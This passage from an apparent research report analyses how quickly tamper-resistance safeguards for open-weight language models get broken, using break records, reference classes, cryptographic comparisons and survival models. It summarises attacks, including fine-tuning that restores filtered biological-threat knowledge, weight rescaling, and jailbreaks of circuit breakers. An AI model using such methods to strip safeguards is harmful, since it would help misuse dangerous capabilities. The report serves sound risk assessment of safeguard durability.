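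The protection can also disappear without an attack. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned protected models on harmless Wikipedia articles and found that circuit breakers quickly became ineffective. A company adapting such a model to its own documents might remove the safeguard without noticing.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues were testing circuit breakers for comparison with a more durable defense. In August 2025 the team removed documents related to biological threats before training began, whereas the methods discussed so far try to hide or disable knowledge that a model has already acquired. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with such threats. The stricter version of the filter dropped all of them, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version passed some of them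 to a second program, which classified their content and kept the harmless ones.

The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had markedly less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one, and had resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

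This is the most impressive result in the record of tamper resistance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe several limits. They write that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good data to be the greater obstacle, and point out that creating WMDP and its training texts cost more than $200,000. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Adding circuit breakers helped with that, but no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant documents in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

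Nobody seems to have published a serious challenge to these particular models for fourteen months. Then, in October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The argument starts from a very small model that predicts a·x, where the right answer is x. If the model is released with a = 0, its output reveals nothing about the answer, but one training step can set a to 1 and make every prediction correct. Removing information therefore does not guarantee that relearning it will be slow.

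The team then rescaled two groups of weights in the released filtered model in opposite directions. The changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers as before, but fine-tuning proceeds differently. After 293 steps on WMDP biology questions, the rescaled model answered 69.3 percent of its training questions correctly, compared with 58.5 percent without rescaling and 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rescaling takes a single pass over part of the weights.

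Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own, but their results support a weaker claim. On questions kept out of the training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 percent and the unfiltered model 60.0 percent, so part of the gap remained, though its size is uncertain with three runs for each setting. They also trained on multiple-choice test questions, which may teach a model how to guess, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had trained on scientific documents. O'Brien and colleagues had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard biology test, so they used a harder selection of questions. Nobody has yet reported running the rescaling attack on that selection for the full 10,000 steps.

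A second challenge from October 2026 concerns the cost of reversing data filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict protein sequences on data that excluded viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took $47 to $79 of computing. The cost grew with model size, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was almost nothing for the smallest models. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*.

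The cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard is unknown, though it may well be low. Maiwald and colleagues put it at less than $100, based on pricing one of the original fine-tuning runs at about $50. But O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models resisted those runs, so the $50 figure is for an attack that failed.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) provide a third piece of evidence in *DETER*, which also proposes an improvement. They filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a filtered model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed 100,000 tokens, fewer than many novels contain. Applying RMU on top of filtering raised that only to 150,000. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured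 different things. Predicting medical prose in general is easier to relearn than the specific facts in a biology test, and the models in *DETER* were much smaller and had trained on far less text.

DETER filters the data and also trains the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the amount of training data an attacker needs to 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as much as with filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may keep growing with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training data. DETER has no known break, partly because its designers claim only that it delays attackers.

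### Months to first break

The table gives the number of months from the first public version of a method to the first known public demonstration against it, up to November 2026. Where the first break is hard to date, the number is an upper limit.

| Safeguard | Published | First public break | Months | What the break showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | March 2024 | August 2024 by conversation, September 2024 with the weights | 5 to 6 | Ten unrelated samples restored 61.6 percent accuracy |
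| RepNoise | May 2024 | August 2024 | 3, or 0 counting its designers' own appendix | Failed other researchers' fine-tuning attacks |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 | Small changes to the attack overturned the result |
| SEAM | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 | 73 to 96 percent success without fine-tuning, an attack it was not designed for |
| StegaStamp | April 2019 | By May 2024 | At most 61 | Detection at or below 43 percent |
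| Tree-Ring | May 2023 | By May 2024 | At most 12 | Detection at or below 43 percent |
| SynthID for images | August 2023 | Disputed claim in 2025 | Unsettled | 79 percent removal, according to the attackers |
| Circuit breakers | June 2024 | July 2024 with the weights, August 2024 by conversation | 1 to 2 | 100 percent success with the weights, over 70 percent by conversation |
| Data filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | August 2025 | October 2026, partial and contested | 14 | Much of the advantage vanished after a cheap change to the weights |
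| PATCHER | June 2026 | None known | 5 so far | Tested only by its designers |
| DETER | November 2026 | None known | Less than 1 so far | Tested only by its designers |

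## Does the past record apply to a new safeguard?

The group behind the six-month-old method could fairly point out that every failure recorded so far is somebody else's. TAR fell to small changes in the fine-tuning, and a different design might not have that weakness. The record bears on the new method only through an argument like this:

1. Most comparable defenses fell soon after capable people seriously attacked them.
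2. The new safeguard resembles those defenses in the ways that matter.
3. Nothing else we know about it outweighs their rate of failure.
4. So we should expect it to fall soon after someone seriously attacks it.

The conclusion is a probability, so it cannot show that any particular safeguard is weak. It also cannot show when the attack will come, which might be next week or never.

Carlini put the argument most plainly in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, his talk to alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems behave as intended). He warned that if they repeated his field's mistakes, they could have nothing to show in ten years. It is easy to build a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs, but both fields need one that behaves well on the worst input anyone can devise. He thought the alignment researchers had the harder version. An automated search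 for attacks needs a score that improves gradually as the attack gets closer to working. A picture has a correct label to score against, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer helps someone build a bomb.

He did suggest that they choose a problem that can be solved without also solving adversarial examples. If a safeguard addresses such a problem, the claim that it resembles the old defenses is much weaker.

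### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. John Venn described the difficulty of choosing one in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any person or thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes with different frequencies. An insurer will get one life expectancy for a man from people of his age and another from people with his illness. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That is sensible, but narrow classes contain few cases, and two equally narrow classes can give different frequencies.

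Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide action. Philosophers had usually treated it as a defect of one theory, that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek suggests treating all probabilities as conditional, so that a safeguard has one chance of failing given that it is a tamper-resistance method and another given that outsiders have tested it. But he concedes that anyone who has to act must still choose which to rely on. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but they cannot settle an individual case, such as that of a developer with one model to release.

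Forecasters use reference classes anyway, because predicting from the details of one case is often less accurate. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls asking a team writing a school textbook how long it would take, and their guesses centered on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took another eight years. Kahneman calls it a fluke that the record predicted this case so accurately. His general argument for the method is that the record gives a baseline, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the particular case.

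Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turns this into a procedure for large construction projects. The planner picks a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The class must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects overran their forecast costs by 45 percent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent, and roads by 20 percent, so anyone who budgeted for a railway from the record of roads would allow for less than half the average overrun. He acknowledges that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

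The forecast for the six-month-old method depends just as much on the choice of reference class. Researchers have published at least hundreds of defenses, and apparently no one has published an attack on most of them. If the class is all published defenses, the method will probably still have no known break in a year, whether or not it is any good.

If we narrow the class to tamper-resistance methods that also reached six months unbroken, only SEAM and the *Deep Ignorance* data filter remain from the last table. Critics published the first challenge to SEAM at 12 months and to the filter at 14, both within the year that the developer is asking about. But SEAM's designers had not claimed protection against the attack that beat it, and the result against the filter is contested. Depending on what counts as a break, either both methods failed or neither did.

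The last candidate is the class of tamper-resistance methods that outsiders have seriously tested. Every such method in the record so far has failed at least in part, which suggests that the new method will probably fail too if someone seriously tests it.

The first class and the last give opposite forecasts because they measure different things. The chance of a *published* break is the chance that someone competent attacks the method, multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method in three gets a serious attack in a given year and that nine such attacks in ten succeed. The chance of a published break that year is then 30 percent. Under these assumptions the method has only a 10 percent chance of being sound, so a developer who took the remaining 70 percent as that chance would be badly wrong. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a safeguard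 should start from the class of tested methods.

### Did the attackers pick easy targets?

People who break defenses choose their targets, and a successful attack makes a better paper than a failed one. If many teams attacked strong defenses, failed, and moved on without publishing, the published record would overstate how often defenses are broken.

Only a large number of unreported successes would change the conclusion. The four re-evaluation studies found that 42 of 44 defenses fell short of their designers' claims. To bring the failure rate down to half, about 40 more defenses would need to have survived serious attacks without anyone reporting it. That seems unlikely in a field that, as Carlini complained in 2020, had too few qualified people even to review its papers.

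Studies that used a rule to choose which defenses to test provide better evidence. The 2017 and 2018 studies did this, and 17 of the 19 defenses they tested failed at least in part.

In his talk, Carlini gave a different answer to the objection that he can always find a bad paper to attack and ought to judge the field by its best work. He showed the best work, a leaderboard of image classifiers whose scores under attack had stopped rising at about 70 percent. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the best researchers have solved the problem. It gives less support to the claim that most defenses get broken, because the classifiers on that leaderboard, though not good enough, perform roughly as well as their scores indicate.

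The first premise is therefore secure for image defenses of 2017 and 2018. It is somewhat less secure for language models, where the researchers hand-picked their sample. For tamper resistance, outsiders have tested only a small share of the published methods, and they did not choose those methods at random.

### Is the new safeguard different in kind?

Every designer can name some way a new safeguard differs from past defenses. A fair test of whether that difference matters is whether checking for it in advance would have identified the few past defenses that survived.

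Most of the obvious explanations for why a defense lasts fail this test. Novelty did not protect the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, which each used a different idea and were all broken. Acceptance at a leading conference did not help either, nor did an adaptive attack run by the designers. Two properties seem to better explain why adversarial training survived. It searched for new attacks throughout training, and its designers made modest claims. But with only two survivors, almost any property they share will seem to explain their success, and TAR lasted only four months even though it also simulated attacks during training.

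The case for an exception to the past record is stronger for three newer kinds of safeguard. One is data filtering, which is the closest of the three to Carlini's advice. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen does not need to recognize every disguised request for instructions. The *Deep Ignorance* filter outlasted the other tamper-resistance methods, although the recent challenge to it shows that missing knowledge may be easy to restore.

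Another safeguard is the secret classifier, a filter on a hosted model whose workings the developer does not disclose. Attackers cannot practice against their own copy, so they have to learn from the answers they get, which slows them down. But MELON, a defense that also depended on secrecy, failed even against attackers who didn't know how it worked.

Monitoring probably changes more. If a developer watches for repeated attempts, closes the accounts behind them and fixes the weaknesses they reveal, an attacker can no longer make thousands of tries without interruption, as the re-evaluation teams mostly could. The teams' results may well overstate how quickly an outsider would defeat a closely monitored system.

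Neither secrecy nor monitoring can help the method in our example, because the attacker will have the weights on a private machine. Only a difference in the mechanism itself would be a reason to set the past record aside. The earlier mechanisms that failed were also new, so the designers would have to explain why this difference matters more than theirs did.

Some differences between image classifiers and language models also favor the attacker. Rando and colleagues point out that image researchers limited the attacker to small changes in a picture, while attackers of language models can type anything, and those with the weights can retrain the model or delete parts of it. They also report a more hopeful view, that blocking one kind of behavior everywhere may be simpler than labeling every picture correctly. At Carlini's talk, Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher, said that a picture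 has around a million continuous values, while a prompt is perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini agreed that this could make the problem much easier to solve, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether someone had solved it.

### What could outweigh the record

Kahneman illustrates adjustment from a baseline with the height of a woman in New York. The best first guess is the average for women in the city, but the guess should be higher if her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. Predicting that a new safeguard will outlast earlier ones requires similar evidence about that safeguard. Good results in its designers' own tests are not enough, because nearly all the broken defenses had those too. Proofs and failed attacks by outsiders are more promising evidence.

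A proof deserves weight only if it covers the system that people will use, and only as far as its assumptions hold. Cryptographers have learned this repeatedly. ML-KEM, for example, is a new encryption standard based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its supporters cite a theorem that would make breaking a typical instance as hard as solving the worst case of a related problem. According to the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026), the best complete proof requires well over 10,000 dimensions, while ML-KEM uses at most 1,024, so the theorem applies to a much larger system than the one people are installing.

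The assumptions behind a security guarantee can also fail. A 2012 paper claimed very strong guarantees for a related scheme, assuming that problems in ideal lattices, a special family of lattices, are hard to solve. Later attacks weakened the case for ideal lattices so much that, in Bernstein's view, no expert would now recommend them as a foundation.

Security proofs are harder to obtain for AI defenses. The certified image defenses had a precise statement to prove, but Rando and colleagues see little hope of a similar guarantee for language models while nobody can formally define the harm or the limits of the attack. A proof of tamper resistance would have to cover every way of changing the weights within the attacker's budget, a far larger set than small alterations to a picture.

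Bernstein also warns about claims that sound like evidence but aren't. In June 2026 a supporter of ML-KEM wrote that no known attack exploiting its structure beats the general-purpose attacks on lattices. Each qualification excluded a known problem: flaws in the software, breaks of systems with a simpler structure, and steady improvement in the general-purpose attacks. A paper from February 2026 had already claimed a small advantage from exploiting that structure, so the sentence was wrong even with its qualifications. Designers of AI safeguards can do the same thing with a threat model by declaring each new attack out of scope, which keeps the safeguard unbroken by definition. A developer should check whether the designers fixed the budget and the permitted attacks before they saw any results.

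### Cryptography as a rival reference class

Among ciphers, the right comparison for a six-month-old AI safeguard is a new one, and new ciphers have a poor record. People trust good ciphers because experts have attacked them for decades without success, and a six-month-old safeguard hasn't been tested for that long.

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, followed all 69 complete submissions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posted in 2017 for its competition to find encryption and signature systems that would withstand quantum computers. He had helped break several entries and design others, so he was not neutral, but he could not select weak targets because he included every submission. He called a system broken if breaking its smallest version was known to be easier than searching for the key of AES-128, a standard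 cipher, a search that NIST estimated would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. He counted doubtful cases as unbroken.

| Group of submissions | Number | Known broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 (48 percent) |
| Not broken during the first round | 48 | 12 (25 percent) |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36 percent) |

Bernstein cites an estimate that about a third of the 15 candidates in the earlier AES contest were broken within 12 months, a slightly better result over a shorter period.

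These systems still did much better than AI defenses, and the percentages understate the gap. Cryptographers count a system as broken when an attack takes less computation than promised, even if that is still too much for anyone to carry out. One entry, EMBLEM, is on the list because of an attack estimated at up to 2¹³⁶ operations. Bernstein records a demonstrated attack for 20 of the 33 broken systems. Counting only those, which is closer to what AI researchers mean by "broken", the failure rate was 29 percent, compared with 95 percent (42 of 44) for the re-evaluated AI defenses.

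The table also gives a rough idea of how much to trust a system that has survived public scrutiny. In the first round, which lasted a little over a year, attackers found weaknesses in 21 of the 33 systems now known to be weak. Of the systems that survived that round, one in four were found to be weak over the next five years or so. Surviving a year of organized attack by motivated experts is therefore real evidence of safety, but not proof. Six months without any recorded attempt is much weaker evidence.

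The systems that NIST's experts chose failed more often than the ones they rejected, 10 of 28 compared with 2 of 20. Bernstein calculates that choosing at random would do this badly less than 1% of the time if the breaks were independent. They weren't, because four of the failures were related systems that fell to the same attack. Counting those four as one gives 7 of 25 for the chosen systems. He suggests that NIST may have favored speed over security, or that being chosen attracted more attacks. If the second explanation is right, some of the rejected systems look secure only because people stopped trying to break them. An obscure AI safeguard may likewise have no known attacks because few people have tried to break it.

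The most striking failure was SIKE. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) traces the idea behind SIKE to 2011. Experts had studied it for years before it failed. They had found attacks on some variants and some ways of using it, but the best general attack was still far too slow to be practical. In 2021 Craig Costello published *The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem*, which is cited in *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022). Judging by the title, he counted the problem's age in SIKE's favor.

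NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on July 5, 2022. Later that month, Castryck and Decru posted an attack that broke it completely. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that their program took less than five minutes on a single processor core to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. The strongest version of SIKE took about 20 hours to break. Bernstein notes that later researchers recovered one of its secrets in 11 seconds.

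SIKE was an extreme case, and a forecaster who predicted every year that it would survive the next one would have been right ten times. But it shows that a defense's age can be misleading even when experts are studying it. An attack may need one idea that nobody has had yet, and the defense shows no sign of weakening until someone has it.

Cryptographers have several advantages that people who build AI safeguards lack. They have an agreed numerical target, so they can usually settle whether an attack counts. Their measurements are imperfect. The designers of Kyber, the system that became ML-KEM, estimated that attacking one version would take anywhere from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵ operations. Still, AI researchers have nothing close to such a target for harmful answers. Cryptographic competitions also give rival designers a strong incentive to break each other's entries, and prizes like Microsoft's add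 a financial one.

Cryptographers can also add a safety margin with little effort. Adding one bit to the key of a good cipher doubles the work of searching for it. Lattice systems have needed such margins because attacks kept improving. A 2010 paper proposed 256 dimensions as enough to require about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, and the cr.yp.to blog describes how later papers repeatedly lowered that figure until designers had to move to much larger sizes. Designers have no comparable way to increase tamper resistance. DETER's twentyfold improvement over filtering alone is impressive for its field, but it is equivalent to adding only four to five bits to a key.

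Finally, cryptographers can keep an older, well-tested layer of encryption underneath the new one, which Bernstein compares to wearing a seatbelt. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no older safeguard with decades of testing to fall back on.

The cipher record therefore gives little reason to expect the six-month-old method to last. It might give more if rival experts had spent a year attacking the method with an agreed target. But nearly every tested defense in the method's class has failed, and the developer has no outside tests or proof to suggest this one is different. The developer should expect it to fail if someone capable seriously attacks it.

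### A proof that a bypass always exists

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) claims to prove that every set of guardrails has some prompt that gets around it, which might seem to make this counting unnecessary. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits," where n is a fixed number. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes another forbidden prompt. So the statement is true of some forbidden prompts.

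Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches all pairs of prompts and proofs until one passes, and outputs that prompt. The program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify such a statement.

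The theorem concerns a fact about the length of programs that the checker cannot verify. The proof does not establish Vassilev's further conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, which is useless but lets no jailbreak through.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a narrower result about guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. If a program's danger depends on its behavior, no automatic guardrail can block all the dangerous programs and no harmless ones. The proof doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones, although a finite list of forbidden programs would not be enough.

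Even if Vassilev is right that a bypass always exists, we can't infer from that how soon anyone will find one. AES-128 has a known bypass, trying keys until one works, but people trust it because the search would take too long. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't provide a way to construct a successful prompt. In the June 2026 announcement from NIST, he described the practical goal as making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, by constantly searching for weaknesses and releasing updates. A developer can keep updating a hosted model but not weights that other people have already downloaded.

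The theorem also covers both strong and weak safeguards, so we can't use it to tell a method that will last ten years from one that will last a week. And it concerns prompts, while the attacker in our example can retrain the model. The developer already had reason to believe that enough fine-tuning would defeat the method. They need to know how much fine-tuning that would take and how long it will be before somebody does it.

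## Estimating how much longer an unbroken safeguard will hold

The developer needs to know whether a capable attacker would succeed, and how soon that is likely to happen. The first is easier to estimate, using a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If researchers have examined a number of similar defenses and broken some of them, the chance that the next one they examine will also fall is

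(broken + 1) / (examined + 2)

The rule starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. It then gives more weight to the rates that better fit the observed results and takes the weighted average. This gives the same estimate as adding two imaginary defenses to the record, one broken and one not, and calculating the share that broke.

Attackers at least partly broke seven of the nine image defenses in the 2018 study, so the rule gives 8/11, or 73 percent. For the language-model defenses of 2025, all twelve of which were broken, it gives 13/14, or 93 percent. The raw frequency there would be 100 percent, which is too confident an estimate from a dozen cases. The rule assumes that the new defense resembles a random draw from the ones examined, but the researchers picked those twelve by hand.

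The rule uses only counts of defenses, so neither percentage includes an estimate of when a safeguard might break. Estimating that requires data on how long earlier defenses lasted.

### Counting the methods that are still standing

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient dying or a machine breaking down. Its central quantity is the hazard, called the break rate here. For safeguards, this is the chance per month that a still unbroken safeguard gets broken.

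The main difficulty is that some cases have not failed when the study ends. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a medical tutorial, gives an invented example in which five of ten intensive-care patients die within a year and three others are censored, two of them because the researchers lost touch with them. We know only that those patients lived at least until the last contact. A safeguard that is still unbroken is also a censored case, because we know its minimum lifetime but not its full one.

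The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses censored cases without guessing how they will end. As the tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, each case contributes information for as long as it is known to be free of the event. Whenever a break occurs, we divide the number of methods broken by the number still under observation just before. The estimated chance of lasting beyond a time t is then

S(t) = product, over every break up to t, of (1 − broken ÷ still under observation)

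The calculation uses the eleven methods whose lifetimes are listed earlier in this report. Where the first break has a range of possible dates, it uses the earliest, except for RepNoise, which it counts as lasting the three months until outsiders broke it. It treats the upper limits on the watermarks' lifetimes as exact. It counts SEAM and the *Deep Ignorance* data filter as broken, although both cases are open to dispute. It counts SynthID as unbroken after 39 months, PATCHER after five months and DETER after less than one month.

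DETER drops out before the first break, which leaves ten methods under observation.

| Month | Under observation | Broken | Share that survives | Chance of lasting beyond this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Circuit breakers | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | RepNoise | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | TAR | 7/8 | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | RMU | 6/7 | 60% |
| 12 | 5 | SEAM and Tree-Ring | 3/5 | 36% |
| 14 | 3 | Data filtering | 2/3 | 24% |
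| 61 | 1 | StegaStamp | 0/1 | 0% |

The number of safeguards under observation falls from seven to five after month five because RMU is broken and PATCHER has no later data. SynthID drops out after month 39 because its data also end there.

Leaving out the three unbroken methods would make safeguards look weaker than they are, because it would exclude any that might last. Only two of the eight broken methods lasted more than a year, so the estimated chance of lasting that long would be 25 percent instead of 36. Counting the three as permanent successes would make safeguards look too strong. Five of the eleven methods, or 45 percent, would then count as having lasted more than a year, even though one of the five, DETER, is less than a month old.

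A method that has already lasted six months has a 40 percent chance of lasting twelve more (S(18)/S(6) = 24/60). This figure is based on five methods, and the two that lasted past 18 months were both watermarks, so their long records are weak evidence about tamper resistance.

Without the watermarks, only the two disputed cases, SEAM and the data filter, remain after month five, so the developer can't answer their question from the data without further assumptions.

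### The table's average break rate

The simplest assumption is that the break rate is the same for every method at every age. The best estimate of that rate is then the number of breaks divided by the total months all the methods were under observation. This estimate uses data from young methods as well as old ones.

The eight methods that are not watermarks had six breaks in 44 months of combined observation, or one every 7.3 months. Including the watermarks gives eight breaks in 156 months, or one every 19.5 months, but StegaStamp and SynthID account for 100 of those months. The 7.3-month figure is better for the six-month-old method, which also has to protect a model from people who hold its weights.

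The figure is still rough because it comes from only six breaks. A standard 90 percent confidence interval runs from one break every 3.7 months to one every 17 months.

Most methods are in the table because somebody attacked them, so the table's rate applies to methods that get about as much attention as TAR or circuit breakers did. An obscure method will probably go longer without a published break.

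### Four forecasts for the six-month-old method

To compare four ways of forecasting, we first assume that breaks come once every six months on average, a round number close to the 7.3 months in the data. What is the chance that the six-month-old method will stay unbroken for twelve more months?

If the break rate is constant, we can divide the time ahead into many short intervals. With a rate of λ per month and n intervals in t months, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches

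S(t) = e^(−λt)

as the intervals get shorter. Here λ is 1/6 and t is 12, so the chance is e⁻², or 14 percent. The six months already survived make no difference, because a method with a constant, known break rate has the same prospects at any age.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same model to AI agents, whose success rate falls as tasks get longer. One rationale for the model is that a longer task has more steps, any of which could end the attempt. The paper also points out that, under a constant failure rate, tasks with an 80 percent chance of success are about a third as long as those with a 50 percent chance. Under this model, our method has a 50 percent chance of lasting at least 4.2 more months and an 80 percent chance of lasting at least 1.3.

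A constant rate is a poor assumption if some methods are much better than others. In the next model, therefore, 5 percent of methods are durable, meaning nobody will ever break them, and the rest are broken at the constant rate. The 5 percent is a guess, though it is close to the share of re-evaluated defenses that performed as claimed (two of 44).

After six months, all the durable methods remain, but only e⁻¹, or 37 percent, of the others. The share of durable methods among the survivors is

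0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e⁻¹) = 12.5 percent

The chance of lasting twelve more months is then 0.125 + 0.875 × e⁻², or 24 percent. This result depends heavily on the initial guess about what share of methods are durable. A guess of 1 percent gives a 16 percent chance, and a guess of 20 percent gives a 49 percent chance.

Methods might instead vary gradually, from very weak to very strong. A common way to model this is to draw each method's break rate from a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. It has a shape k, which determines how similar the methods are, and a scale parameter β, measured here in months. Averaging e^(−λt) over all the possible rates gives

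S(t) = (β / (β + t))^k

With k = 4 and β = 24 months, the average rate is 4/24, or one break every six months as before. The chance that a method which has lasted six months will last twelve more is

S(18) / S(6) = (30/42)⁴ = 26 percent

Surviving six months raises β from 24 to 30, so the average rate among the survivors is 4/30, or one break every 7.5 months.

The shape matters as much here as the durable share did in the previous model. With k = 1 and β = 6, the average rate is unchanged but rates vary much more between methods, and the answer rises to 50 percent. Nobody has enough data to say which shape is right for AI safeguards.

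The last forecast, Gott's rule, needs only the method's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969. If there is nothing special about the moment when we observe something, we are equally likely to be at any point in its total lifetime. Its future will be at least twice as long as its past only if we are in the first third. In general,

chance that the future lasts at least Y times the present age = 1 / (1 + Y)

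Twelve months is twice six, so the chance is one third.

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) showed that this rule amounts to assuming a break rate of one divided by the age. At six months the rate would be one in six per month, the same as in the constant-rate model, but by 18 months it would fall to one in 18. The rule therefore assumes, without any evidence about safeguards, that each method becomes safer at a particular speed.

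The table below shows how the answers change over a longer period and with the rates found in the data. In the durable-share model, these rates apply to the methods that are not durable.

| Model | 12 more months, one break per 6 months | 36 more months, one break per 6 months | 12 more months, one break per 7.3 months | 12 more months, one break per 19.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 14% | 0.2% | 19% | 54% |
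| 5 percent durable, the rest at a constant rate | 24% | 13% | 28% | 57% |
| Gamma, shape 4 | 26% | 4% | 31% | 59% |
| Gott's rule | 33% | 14% | 33% | 33% |

At a rate of one break per 7.3 months, forecasts of the chance that the safeguard will hold for another year range from 19 to 33 percent. This range understates the uncertainty because the rate is estimated from only six breaks. Across the rate's 90 percent confidence interval, the constant-rate forecast runs from 4 to 49 percent.

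The three-year forecasts differ much more. Under a constant rate the method is almost certain to fail, while the durable-share model gives it a 13 percent chance of surviving. Nearly all of that 13 percent is the share of durable methods among those that reach six months, so the forecast mostly reflects the initial guess about how many methods are durable. A developer who needs a safeguard to last three years shouldn't rely on any of these models to show that it will.

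### Why Gott's rule is a poor guide here

Gott's rule is attractive because it needs no data, and it has passed some tests. Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day in 1993 when his paper appeared. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the ranges Gott had predicted with 95 percent confidence.

Caves objected that such ranges are too wide to be a serious test. Gott's range for the musical *Cats* was 100 more days to 415 more years. For our six-month-old method, the range would be about five more days to more than 19 more years.

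The rule does worse when we know something about how long such things usually last. Caves pointed out that it gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living beyond 150. He also collected the ages of his colleagues' dogs and, for each of the six over ten years old, offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not reach twice its age. He offered Gott two-to-one odds, although the rule gives each dog an even chance of living that long.

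In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) concluded that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. His earlier paper of the same title had found the rule appropriate only when we cannot identify any typical time scale, past or future. We do know one for tamper resistance, since most methods that outsiders attacked lasted months rather than days or decades.

StegaStamp shows how the rule can go wrong with an old safeguard. In April 2024 it had gone unbroken for five years, so the rule would have given it an even chance of lasting five more, but the attack that defeated it appeared the next month.

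Caves also described a compromise in which the break rate falls with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule. With a time scale of six months and a setting halfway between a constant rate and Gott's rule, his formula gives our method a 23 percent chance of lasting another year. This is close to the forecasts from the durable-share and gamma models, but the halfway setting is arbitrary too.

### Why older survivors look safer

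The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have more time ahead of them. The writer Nassim Taleb attributed it to some things growing more robust as they survive shocks. A published safeguard stays the same, so surviving attacks doesn't make it more robust.

Ord shows that the effect does not require anything to improve. Suppose we have an atom of an unknown radioactive substance that decays at a constant rate. The longer the atom lasts, the more likely it is that the substance decays slowly, so we should raise our estimate of how much longer the atom will last, even though the atom has not changed.

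In both the durable-share and gamma models, each method has a constant break rate. Weak methods tend to fail early, which leaves a higher proportion of strong ones. The average break rate among the survivors therefore falls, even though no single method gets safer.

This also connects Laplace's rule to Gott's. If we treat each month as a separate trial with an unknown but constant chance of a break, and consider every possible chance equally likely, then after n unbroken months the probability of m more is

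(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

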